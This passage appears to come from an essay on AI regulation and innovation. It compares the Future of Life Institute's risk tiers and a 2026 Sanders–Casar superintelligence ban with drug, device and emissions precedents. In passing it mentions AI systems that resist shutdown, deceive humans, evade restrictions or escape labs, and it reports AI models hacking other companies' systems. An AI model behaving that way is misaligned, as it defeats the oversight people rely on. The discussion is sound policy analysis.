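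A government can forbid the research that its own standard requires, as the United States did with cannabis. For about half a century, the US government licensed only one grower, the University of Mississippi, to supply cannabis to researchers. To win FDA approval for a cannabis medicine, a company had to run large trials with the product it meant to sell, and it could not sell the university's cannabis. This pushed some of the research abroad. A British company grew its plants in England, and the FDA approved its epilepsy drug, Epidiolex, in 2018. The US government began to license more growers in 2021.

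The American rule on supersonic flight is a more mixed case. Since 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration has barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. The purpose was to protect people from sonic booms, but the rule limits speed rather than noise, so an engineer could not comply by making a supersonic airliner quieter.

The rule still let Concorde cross the Atlantic at full speed, and it let the agency authorise test flights over land. Boom Supersonic, an American company, used such an authorisation in January 2025 to fly a small jet faster than sound over California, and reported that no audible boom reached the ground. Supersonic airliners also faced obstacles other than the rule. Congress had stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the rule, and Concorde's fuel bills would have been a problem under any law. In June 2025 President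 Trump ordered the agency to repeal the speed limit and regulate noise instead. Final noise rules were due by mid-2027, so in 2026 the United States was partway between a ban on speed and a standard for noise.

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The most detailed version of Tegmark's idea is a table of risk tiers in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The table sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it can do many things nobody specifically trained it to do. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general model, across a broad range of tasks). The institute defines artificial general intelligence,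 or AGI, as a system strong in all three.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release | Examples in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing | Probably Siri |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities | GPT-3, AlphaFold |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set level | OpenAI's o3 |
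| RT3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that people can control the system | None |
| RT4 | Over 10^27 FLOP to train, or over 10^20 FLOP per second to run | Prohibited | Prohibited | None known |

RT0 imposes no duties, but it covers fewer systems than it seems to. Even a free chess program on a phone belongs in RT1, because it beats every human expert and so counts as strong in intelligence.

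Systems in RT1 need an audit in every country where people can use them, including attempts by testers to make them misbehave. AlphaFold is in this tier. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark was content to leave AlphaFold to trial and error and lawsuits, which is a milder position than the one in his institute's table. An audit is a modest burden for a company with a profitable product, but it could easily cost more than a free program will ever earn. Unless governments pay for the audits, RT1 could amount to a ban on much hobby and university software.

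RT2 requires companies to quantify their systems' risks. For a self-driving car, which would be in this tier if it drove as well as an expert, a company can count crashes per million miles. Estimating the chance that a general chatbot will help someone cause a disaster is much harder. The institute compares this tier to nuclear power, where it says companies must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. That is 100 times stricter than the benchmark the US nuclear regulator uses. The tier also includes at least one system that seems harmless. The institute gives MuZero, a 2019 program that learned to play chess, Go and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence, which puts it in RT2 alongside o3.

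In RT3 the standard becomes a de facto ban on release. A developer must prove mathematically that people can control the system, including that it will never resist being turned off. Nobody knows how to do this for a large neural network. The Future of Life Institute itself writes of AGI that "we have no idea how to control it". The institute answers the question of whether AGI is inevitable by citing technologies that people have banned, such as human cloning, and then recommends safety standards as all that is needed. It seems to expect the standard to act as a ban, at least for now.

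The institute suggests a way to comply. AI systems would write ordinary computer code that does what a neural network has learned to do, along with a proof that the code meets its specification, and companies would release the code instead of the network. This is less far-fetched than it was, because AI has become much better at computer-checked proofs since early 2025. But a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. Whether a system "never resists being turned off" depends on people, power supplies and other computers, and nobody has yet described all of these mathematically.

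Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute with Tegmark, published a version that is easier to satisfy. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, an RT3 system needs a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, but not a formal proof. Developers can't show this convincingly today either, though ordinary progress in testing could change that. Both versions also let a developer train an RT3 system once an authority has approved its safety plan, so they allow the research that a safety case would need.

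RT4 is an outright prohibition until governments agree to lift the limit on compute. It has the same weakness as the speed limit on aircraft, because compute, like speed, is only a stand-in for harm. A developer who trained a model with 10^28 FLOP and proved it safe would still be breaking the rule. But officials can measure compute before anyone knows what a model can do. In Aguirre's version, an international agency could raise the limit if that were safe, or lower it if better algorithms made smaller models more dangerous. RT4 is therefore a conditional ban, though no company could meet the condition alone.

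In early 2025, the table would have required OpenAI to register o3 and estimate its risks. By late 2026 it would be far more restrictive, because the leading models are general, match experts in many fields and can work for hours on software tasks without supervision. That puts them in RT3 at least.

Some models are probably in RT4, though companies seldom publish the figures needed to confirm this. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That was among the largest training runs known at the time. Epoch also found that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four to five times a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs passed 10^27 FLOP around the start of 2026 and reached several times that by the end of the year.

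Smaller models might be in RT4 too. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the counting method in Keep the Future Human includes the larger model's training compute in the smaller model's total. A translation app could therefore exceed 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre may not intend this, since he applies RT4 to models that "also" exceed the limit, which might mean only those already in RT3, but the institute's table has no such qualification.

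The limit on running a model is also unclear. It is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2024. Aguirre defines the rate by the compute behind a single series of outputs, then says that the speed of the whole computer cluster is a good approximation. One conversation needs a tiny fraction of the limit, but a popular chatbot answering all its users at once could exceed it. A regulator would have to choose between the two measures, and the most popular products could be illegal under the second.

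### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI and set up a system of government approval to follow the pause.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. In an early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined it as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier wording might well have covered the leading models already on sale. The later wording is harder to apply, partly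 because a system could beat the average adult at most tasks and still lose to a specialist at nearly all of them.

Ball had predicted this kind of difficulty a year earlier. In Shapira's transcript, Ball imagined an AI system that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up many sciences and was better than any human at law and programming. He thought it would probably exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. Such a system would probably be illegal under the bill. He expected that in practice a ban would mean permitting GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7 because GPT-7 seemed too frightening.

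Under an alternative definition that avoids this problem, the bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No hospital or software company needs a product that can do that, so this part would forbid little that people want. The difficulty is finding out whether a system has that ability.

The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, which is a hundredth of the RT4 limit and about half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Many specialised tools would indeed be below the threshold, but every company at the frontier would have to stop developing new general models.

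The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan reports that companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. This part of the bill is close to Tegmark's "FDA for AI", but developers can do nothing to bring it into force, whereas the sunscreen companies had a regulator to apply to. A president who left posts empty, or a Congress that refused to fund the department, could make the pause last indefinitely.

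The harshest part of the bill bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "superintelligence precursor" traits. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. One listed trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others are a system's ability to get around restrictions in order to hack computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

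In the *Reason* article, Del Schlangen claims that the bill covers AI already in use. He bases this on a press release in which the bill's sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers systems that can "automate" it.

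This criticism is correct on the text that Reason quotes, and may even be too mild. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one, so a literal reading of the trait about deceiving humans would cover far more than frontier models. Because the bill forbids possession, it could also apply to a university researcher who had downloaded such a model to study it. Prosecutors might not prosecute these people, but the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, with prison terms of up to 20 years, so a cautious company would avoid anything close to what the bill prohibits.

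Schlangen's complaint that the bill bans systems for what they could do, rather than for harm they have done, is weaker. All pre-market approval judges products by what they could do, as when the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve thalidomide.

The closest the sponsors have come to a reply is an interview with Casar released on 11 November, just before the *Reason* article. He said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the next Congress and might win Republican support. Such a bill could drop the traits that make the current bill apply to ordinary chatbots. It would still need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once and never defines.

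The sponsors could also accept that the bill covers current AI and defend it on that basis. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems. It also cites the companies' promises. Meta said it would "stop development" of technology it could not operate safely, OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outran its safeguards. On this view, the bill would hold the companies to commitments they had already made. But those commitments were conditional, and a company could resume development once its safeguards were good enough, which the bill's ban on superintelligence does not allow.

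The early September summary contains another possible defence. It has the new agency supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might keep a model by removing the forbidden one. This could work for knowledge about weapons, but it would be harder for the ability to speed up AI research, because much of that research is programming, and a model that couldn't help with it would be much worse at programming.

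Some people inside the industry support the bill anyway. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. He also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Others who want stricter rules do not support it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has asked for an AI agency since 2023 and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written before the full text was out, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent American ban on all research into superhuman AI because he thinks it is too broad and would leave the United States behind.

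### Can anyone do the research?

Ball's best argument against a ban is that it would prevent the research needed to justify lifting it. He told Tegmark that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. Researchers would have to build "at least big parts of it" and study them in a constrained setting. Ball thinks exempting an approved group from the ban would be dangerous too, because that group, perhaps as part of a global government cartel, would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

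How much this matters depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. The test described earlier, in which researchers look for deceptive models among 100, doesn't need a superintelligence, and safety researchers can do a lot of similar work on existing models. But a method that works on today's models might fail on one that is much better at hiding what it is doing, so somebody would eventually have to test the method on a model like that.

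Tegmark's answer can be drawn from his example of biology, where scientists who work with dangerous viruses need special laboratories, graded by biosafety level, and advance approval for some experiments. They can still do the experiments. RT3 of the institute's table likewise allows training under an approved plan and saves the strictest requirement for release. The Sanders–Casar bill, however, forbids anyone to develop or even possess systems with a precursor trait. Of the proposals discussed here, it comes closest to repeating the cannabis problem.

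Licensing laboratories would only partly address Ball's worry about monopoly. Several competing laboratories could hold licences, as they do in virology, which would make a cartel less likely. But training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies can afford it, whatever the rules, and each additional licensed laboratory is another place from which a dangerous system could escape.

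### Conditional bans

When critics object that nothing can yet meet a strict safety standard, its supporters can reasonably reply that the standard may still be right if the product is dangerous enough.

If no useful test exists, a regulator has to choose between allowing the product and making people wait. By the earlier calculation, waiting is worthwhile if the expected harm, p × H, is greater than the benefit people lose in the meantime. In the example of the powerful model whose harm nobody could undo, a 2% chance of $50 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion. If people lose $300 million in benefits each year, waiting for a way to make the model safe is worthwhile for just over three years at most.

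The same calculation works for extinction, though the numbers are very rough. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, which is close to the value American agencies use, Ball's guess of 0.01% gives an expected loss of $8 trillion. Suppose that delaying superintelligence would remove the whole risk. Even on Ball's figure, the delay would be worth its cost for up to eight years at $1 trillion a year, or for just under ten months at $10 trillion a year. On Tegmark's figure of more than 90%, it would be worth its cost for thousands of years at either annual cost. The calculation leaves out future generations, which favours Ball, and assumes that nobody else builds the system during the delay, which favours Tegmark.

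A ban can be proportionate, but its supporters should call it a conditional ban. "Safety standard" suggests that a competent company could comply if it made some effort, as most drug makers and restaurants do. "Conditional ban" leads people to ask what would end the ban and who could make that happen. The conditions in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* depend on scientists and the public. The government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no published condition.

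Marcus prefers Aguirre's wording, which sets a condition that developers could meet themselves. Companies could keep making narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems "if and when" they demonstrate to a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that alignment, control and oversight are good enough. Nobody can do this yet, so the rule would begin as a ban on such systems. But a company that solved the problem could get the ban lifted for its own system without waiting for Congress, which gives it a reason to try.

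Even a justified ban on one product might do too much damage to the field around it. Tegmark describes AI development as "branching into two paths", one towards controllable tools and the other towards superintelligence, and says a country can block the second while speeding up the first. The Delaney Clause worked roughly like this for sweeteners, because chemists who couldn't sell one compound could use the same skills to find another. Aircraft makers had a harder time after 1973, because engineers who knew how to build a supersonic airliner had no similar product to design for the routes that the rule closed.

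AI is somewhere between the two. A ban on RT3 and RT4 systems would leave companies free to invent in protein folding, medical imaging and driving, where a specialised system can be excellent without being general. But it would forbid the leading laboratories' main product, and specialised tools increasingly depend on that product because programmers use general models to write the tools' code. When the institute published its table, the best model on the market was in RT2, on the permitted path, but less than two years later its successors are on the prohibited path.

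## What has required testing done to innovation?

A safety standard that falls short of a ban can still reduce the number of inventions or delay them. The best evidence comes from medicine, because the United States has tightened its rules for drugs and relaxed them for some medical devices, and economists have compared what inventors did before and after. In both fields, required testing has reduced invention considerably but not ended it. The reduction seems to be largest when regulators require a product to be tested as if it were more dangerous than it is.

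### Thalidomide

In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. Since 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, American law had required companies to show the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA's Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because Merrell had sent little clinical evidence, and too little on long-term toxicity in particular. By autumn 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and its German maker withdrew it that November.

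The official American toll from thalidomide is 17 babies, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a tiny fraction of the figure Tegmark gave in the debate. In about half of these cases, the pills came from overseas, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*. The true number is probably higher. Merrell had sent the drug to more than 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and nearly 20,000 patients took it, including 624 pregnant women. When the German maker withdrew the drug, Merrell wrote to only 37 of those doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Perhaps 100 to 200 Americans are living with injuries from the drug today.

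If the United States had approved thalidomide, the toll there would have been far worse. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who went to Europe in 1962 to investigate, estimated that the drug had harmed as many as 6,000 babies in West Germany. The United States had a little over three times as many people, so at the same rate the drug would have harmed about 20,000 babies there.

Some critics think the FDA was lucky. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the agency never rejected thalidomide. It was still reviewing the drug when news of the harm arrived from Europe, and might well have approved it eventually. This may be right, but the 14-month delay gave the evidence time to appear. That kind of protection depends on other countries using the product first. A country that held back an AI model while the rest of the world used it could learn in the same way, but if every country held it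 back, reviewers would have to find the danger themselves.

Kelsey was also applying the 1938 law, so thalidomide is better evidence for requiring proof of safety than for the stricter law that followed. The scandal helped Senator Estes Kefauver pass a drug bill that had been stuck for years. The resulting 1962 amendments required companies to show in controlled trials that a drug works, in addition to proving it safe. They also ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over trials in humans, through which thalidomide had reached American patients.

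### Counting the missing drugs

The number of new medicines fell sharply after the amendments. The economist Sam Peltzman studied this fall in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). According to Econlib's summary of his work, companies introduced about 43 drugs a year with new active ingredients before the amendments and 16 a year afterwards. New combinations of existing drugs also fell by about two-thirds.

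Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs varied with demand, measured by figures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then projected how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. The projection was close to the pre-1962 rate, so he attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the amendments. After allowing for the useless drugs they kept out, he concluded that the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

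The weakness of this method is that it counts anything else that reduced the supply of new drugs after 1962 as an effect of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several possibilities. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide had made doctors and drug companies more cautious, regardless of the law. Toxicology had also become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies would have done some of the extra tests anyway to avoid lawsuits.

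People also disagreed about how many of the missing drugs were worth having. Peltzman used ratings from hospitals, state benefit panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that less than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. The FDA asked expert panels to review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962. The panels found only 12% effective for everything their makers claimed, and the agency eventually judged about a third ineffective. That figure isn't strictly comparable with Peltzman's, partly because the FDA's review covered many reformulations of older ingredients. But even if a third of the earlier drugs were useless and every later one worked, the number of useful new drugs would still have fallen from about 29 a year to 16.

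Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from other causes. British companies had the same scientific knowledge and had been through the same thalidomide shock, but until 1971 Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked. The table shows how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and brought to market per million dollars spent on research about five years earlier, in 1963 prices.

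| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, the number of drugs produced per dollar of research had fallen almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. The research cost of one American drug rose from about $4 million to about $26 million. If it had risen only as fast as Britain's, it would have reached about $12 million. Drugs per dollar then fell by more than half in Britain around the time it tightened its rules, while they fell by about a quarter in the United States.

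Their statistical model attributes the whole British decline, about 15% a year, to causes other than American regulation. It then estimates how much further American productivity dropped after 1962. The extra drop was 0.85 in natural logarithms, so by this estimate the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by about 2.3 (e^0.85). The lowest of their main estimates was about 1.8. Regulation explained more than a third of the total rise in costs, leaving a large share to other causes.

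This is better evidence than Peltzman's, but Britain is not a perfect comparison, because it began its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies that hoped to sell in America had to satisfy the FDA too. Both facts would make the estimate too low. Grabowski and colleagues also had only two years of British data from before the amendments, so an unusual year or two could have distorted the result.

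Some American companies began testing and selling new drugs abroad first. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, looked at drugs discovered in American laboratories that went on sale in Britain. In 1960–62, two-thirds of them had gone on sale in the United States first. In 1972–74, nearly two-thirds either went on sale later in the United States or were not yet sold there. Large American companies ran almost all their first human trials at home before 1966, but about half of them abroad by 1974.

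Small companies could not move so easily, and the expense of testing became a barrier to competition. The number of firms that introduced at least one new drug fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. Over the same period, the four largest companies' share of new drugs, weighted by sales, rose from 24% to 49%, while their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%.

The number of new drugs has since recovered, though the cost of developing them has not come back down. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, slightly more than the yearly average before the amendments. Its reviews have also become faster since 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees and it agreed to meet review targets. In 1998 it even approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep the drug away from pregnant women.

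### Trials for the average patient

Counting drugs does not address Ball's complaint that the FDA's trials are unsuited to personalised medicine. Ball says in Shapira's transcript that there is "kind of no such thing as cancer", meaning that one name covers many different failures of the body.

Suppose that 30% of patients with some disease recover without treatment, and that a drug cures another 5% and does nothing for the rest. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, the drug would produce about five extra recoveries, which could easily be due to chance, so the company would probably abandon a drug that cures one patient in 20.

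If doctors can identify those patients in advance, though, a small trial of them alone would show the effect clearly, and the FDA has accepted evidence of this kind. In 2017 it approved the cancer drug pembrolizumab for tumours with a particular genetic defect anywhere in the body, based on evidence from 149 patients. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy they had designed for his mutation alone, and the FDA took about a week to allow it. Later that year its leaders outlined a route to approval for similar made-to-order treatments.

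So the FDA's rules slowed the move away from the old kind of trial, though they did not lock it in as firmly as Ball suggests. Nobody knows how many personalised treatments companies never attempted because they couldn't see how to get them approved, and that loss would not appear in any of the studies above.

### Medical devices in a lower class

The FDA has sorted medical devices into three risk classes since 1976. Makers of low-risk devices (Class I) generally only have to register. Makers of moderate-risk devices (Class II) usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need clinical evidence and full approval. In a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

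The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, where the rules are lighter. To measure the effect of the stricter rules, Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compares each device type that moved with similar types that didn't. If the two groups followed the same trend for years and then diverged after the move, the lighter rules probably caused the gap.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
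|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up at least 140%, from 8 a year | Up about 62%, but uncertain |
| New companies | Up 600%, from one every ten years | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No clear change | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

Moving devices from Class III to Class II had the larger effect on invention. The 600% increase was from a small base, with about seven new companies per device type in ten years instead of one. The patents were also better, in that other inventors cited them two to three times as often. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. The FDA took nearly a decade to move one of the devices, the soft contact lens, to Class II, and the change led to a patent that the stock market valued at $930 million.

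These results come from only 12 device types, and the price estimate comes from three of them. Safety may also have declined slightly. Rogers found no statistically reliable change in serious adverse events overall, but the preferred estimate includes a sizeable rise in hospitalisations.

Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on invention, as one would expect when the rules were lighter to begin with. The increase in patents is not statistically significant in the comparison Rogers prefers. The estimated fall in prices is 32% when a language model matches devices to medical procedures and about 13% when human coders do.

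Surprisingly, devices seem to have become safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company could often defend itself in court by showing that it had met the Class II requirements, but it lost this defence when its device moved to Class I. Safety improved more at large companies, which had more to lose. This fits Shavell's model of liability and supports Ball's preference for liability, at least for familiar products of modest risk.

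In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler questions the safety result. He was discussing an earlier version of the study, but the problem he describes is in the FDA's data. The agency's database of adverse events added reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I happened around the same time. Counts from before these additions are low for every device, which makes them a poor baseline, and two groups could appear to follow the same trend only because the database recorded few events for either.

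Rogers checks the result in several ways, for example by dividing adverse events by the number of procedures. Rogers also looks at a group of devices that moved to Class I in 2015, whose makers were already open to lawsuits. The devices did not become safer. Rogers takes this as evidence for the liability explanation, and against the idea that companies simply report fewer problems once the FDA stops reviewing a device. But it doesn't answer Fiedler, because the database was not expanding in the same way then, so one would also expect no improvement then if the earlier improvement came from changes in reporting. The increase in patents that mention safety supports Rogers better, since it doesn't depend on the database.

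Fiedler also doubts that the results for Class III apply to other devices in that class. The FDA moved these types out of Class III because they looked safer than the rest, so full approval was most likely to be excessive for them. It is less likely to be excessive for a new kind of heart valve, because nobody yet knows how it fails.

Rogers accepts that the study is about established devices. It estimates that a type should be on the market for about 30 years before it can move from Class III to Class II without becoming less safe, and about 63 years before it can move from Class II to Class I, though the second figure is very imprecise. More than 80% of Class III types have been on the market for over 30 years, so many of them may be in too high a class. AI companies replace their best models within months, and the safety record of one model may be little help in predicting the safety of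 the next. The device evidence is a good reason to lower the requirements for older, specialised AI tools once people know how they fail, but it is a weak guide to frontier models.

### The first product of its kind

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern compared how long the FDA took to approve the first high-risk device of each kind with how long it took to approve later ones. The first took 34% longer, an extra 7.2 months. Stern estimated that this delay would add at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

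Stern found that technical novelty had little to do with the first company's longer wait for approval. Approval was quicker once the FDA had published guidelines on the evidence it required. The regulator's uncertainty about its own requirements seems to delay the first company, and competitors benefit once those requirements are settled. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because the wait would hurt them most.

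This complicates Tegmark's prediction that AI companies would race to be the first to meet a standard. A company that expects to spend months helping the regulator work out its rules might prefer to let a rival go first. Earlier research on drugs found an advantage for the first applicant, so going first isn't always a disadvantage. Clear requirements would probably reduce the disadvantage where it exists.

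### Cleaner cars

Drug and device rules mostly require companies to prove something about a product they have already invented. A standard can also require a product that doesn't exist yet. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told car makers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in exhaust by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later, although no company was selling a car that could do this.

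Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill could stop car production. In 1972 General Motors told the government that it might have to shut down production completely if it had to put catalytic converters on all its 1975 models. A converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Eugène Houdry, a French engineer, had developed one for cars in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined it.

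The law gave companies a reason to solve the remaining problems. Engineers at Corning, a glass company, developed a ceramic honeycomb that gave the exhaust a large surface to react on, and the government required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. Most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year, and production continued. Because the law limited exhaust emissions but left the design to the manufacturer, Honda was able to meet the 1975 standard with a new engine and no converter.

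The companies were partly right about the timetable. The government postponed the 1975 standard by a year, Congress postponed it again, and the full cuts in unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide took effect only in 1980 and 1981. Congress also relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides. The law probably worked as well as it did because officials could measure exhaust accurately, a promising device already existed, and Congress was willing to move the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's requirement for a formal proof of control over the most capable AI has none of these advantages so far, so the catalytic converter is only modest evidence that the requirement would lead to a way of proving control.

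People often cite the converter to show that industry exaggerates the cost of rules. Government forecasts also tend to be too high. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them American and about pollution or safety at work. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only three.

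But for ordinary rules by the two main American agencies, the predicted cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, was about as likely to be too low as too high. Total costs were often lower than expected because some companies didn't comply or there was less pollution to remove than officials had thought, and in those cases the benefits were smaller too. Invention did lower the cost per unit in some cases, especially where companies could choose how to comply or could trade permits. This supports Tegmark's preference for leaving the method to the company.

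### French firms and phone apps

Critics of AI regulation also cite two well-known studies of rules that require no safety tests. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour law, which imposes many extra duties on a firm when it reaches 50 employees, such as setting up a works council. Firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and when demand for their products rose, they responded with fewer new patents than other firms. They estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5% to 6%. Most of the loss is in small improvements, since an invention that will take a firm far beyond 50 employees is still worth pursuing.

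Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store before and after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018 (*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, 2022). About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many that disappeared had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. The researchers estimate that in the long run the law reduces the value people get from apps by about a third, not counting any benefit to their privacy.

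Neither study measures the effect of safety testing. The French duties depend on how many people a firm employs, whatever it makes, and the privacy law limits what companies may do with personal data without requiring app makers to prove anything to a regulator before launch. Both studies are still relevant to how lawmakers set thresholds. If an AI law applies above a certain company size or amount of training compute, some developers will probably stay just below it. The app study also suggests that a rule covering millions of small products can remove many of them from the market, even without requiring approval before launch.

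### The cost of complying with AI laws

The published figures for AI laws are mostly forecasts. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking the system another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, predicted that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the underlying cost figures objected that the think tank had applied them too widely. The highest figures were for companies that weren't already doing any of the required work, and most AI systems would not count as high-risk.

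American laws on frontier models have required less. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had several language models estimate how many hours of work New York's RAISE bill would create for a developer in the first year. The estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours. They are weak evidence, but even the highest would cost only $560,000 at $200 an hour, which is less than 1% of the training bill for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

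The same sum could put a small developer out of business, so the effect on invention depends heavily on which systems are in the tier. If only the few most expensive models each year need approval, the paperwork will be a tiny share of their cost. But requiring audits for everything in the Future of Life Institute's RT1 could affect free software the way the privacy law affected apps.

For the largest developers, delay would cost far more than paperwork. Suppose a new model earns its maker an extra $1 billion a month for the four months before competitors catch up. If only that company has to wait a month for approval, it loses $1 billion, and a delay as long as the one Stern measured would eliminate the whole advantage. If all its competitors face the same wait, the company can still have its four-month lead, only later, and the people who would have used the model are harmed most by the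 delay. A rival in a country without this review could release its model in the meantime and take the customers.

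## When is a slippery-slope argument sound?

A critic could accept everything so far about the costs of testing and still oppose a cheap, useful AI rule for fear of what it might lead to. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the chance that others will later bring about decision B, which that person opposes. In AI, A might be a law requiring companies to test frontier models for help with bioweapons, and B a ban on all new frontier models.

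Volokh thinks the question is whether later voters, legislators and judges will draw the line between A and B where A's supporters do. Supporters often reply that anyone can tell the two apart, but he thinks that doesn't answer the question. His main example is gun registration, which everyone can distinguish from confiscation. A gun owner who doesn't mind registering might still oppose it, because a later government would know which houses to search. A may also lead to B by changing the minds of only a few swing voters.

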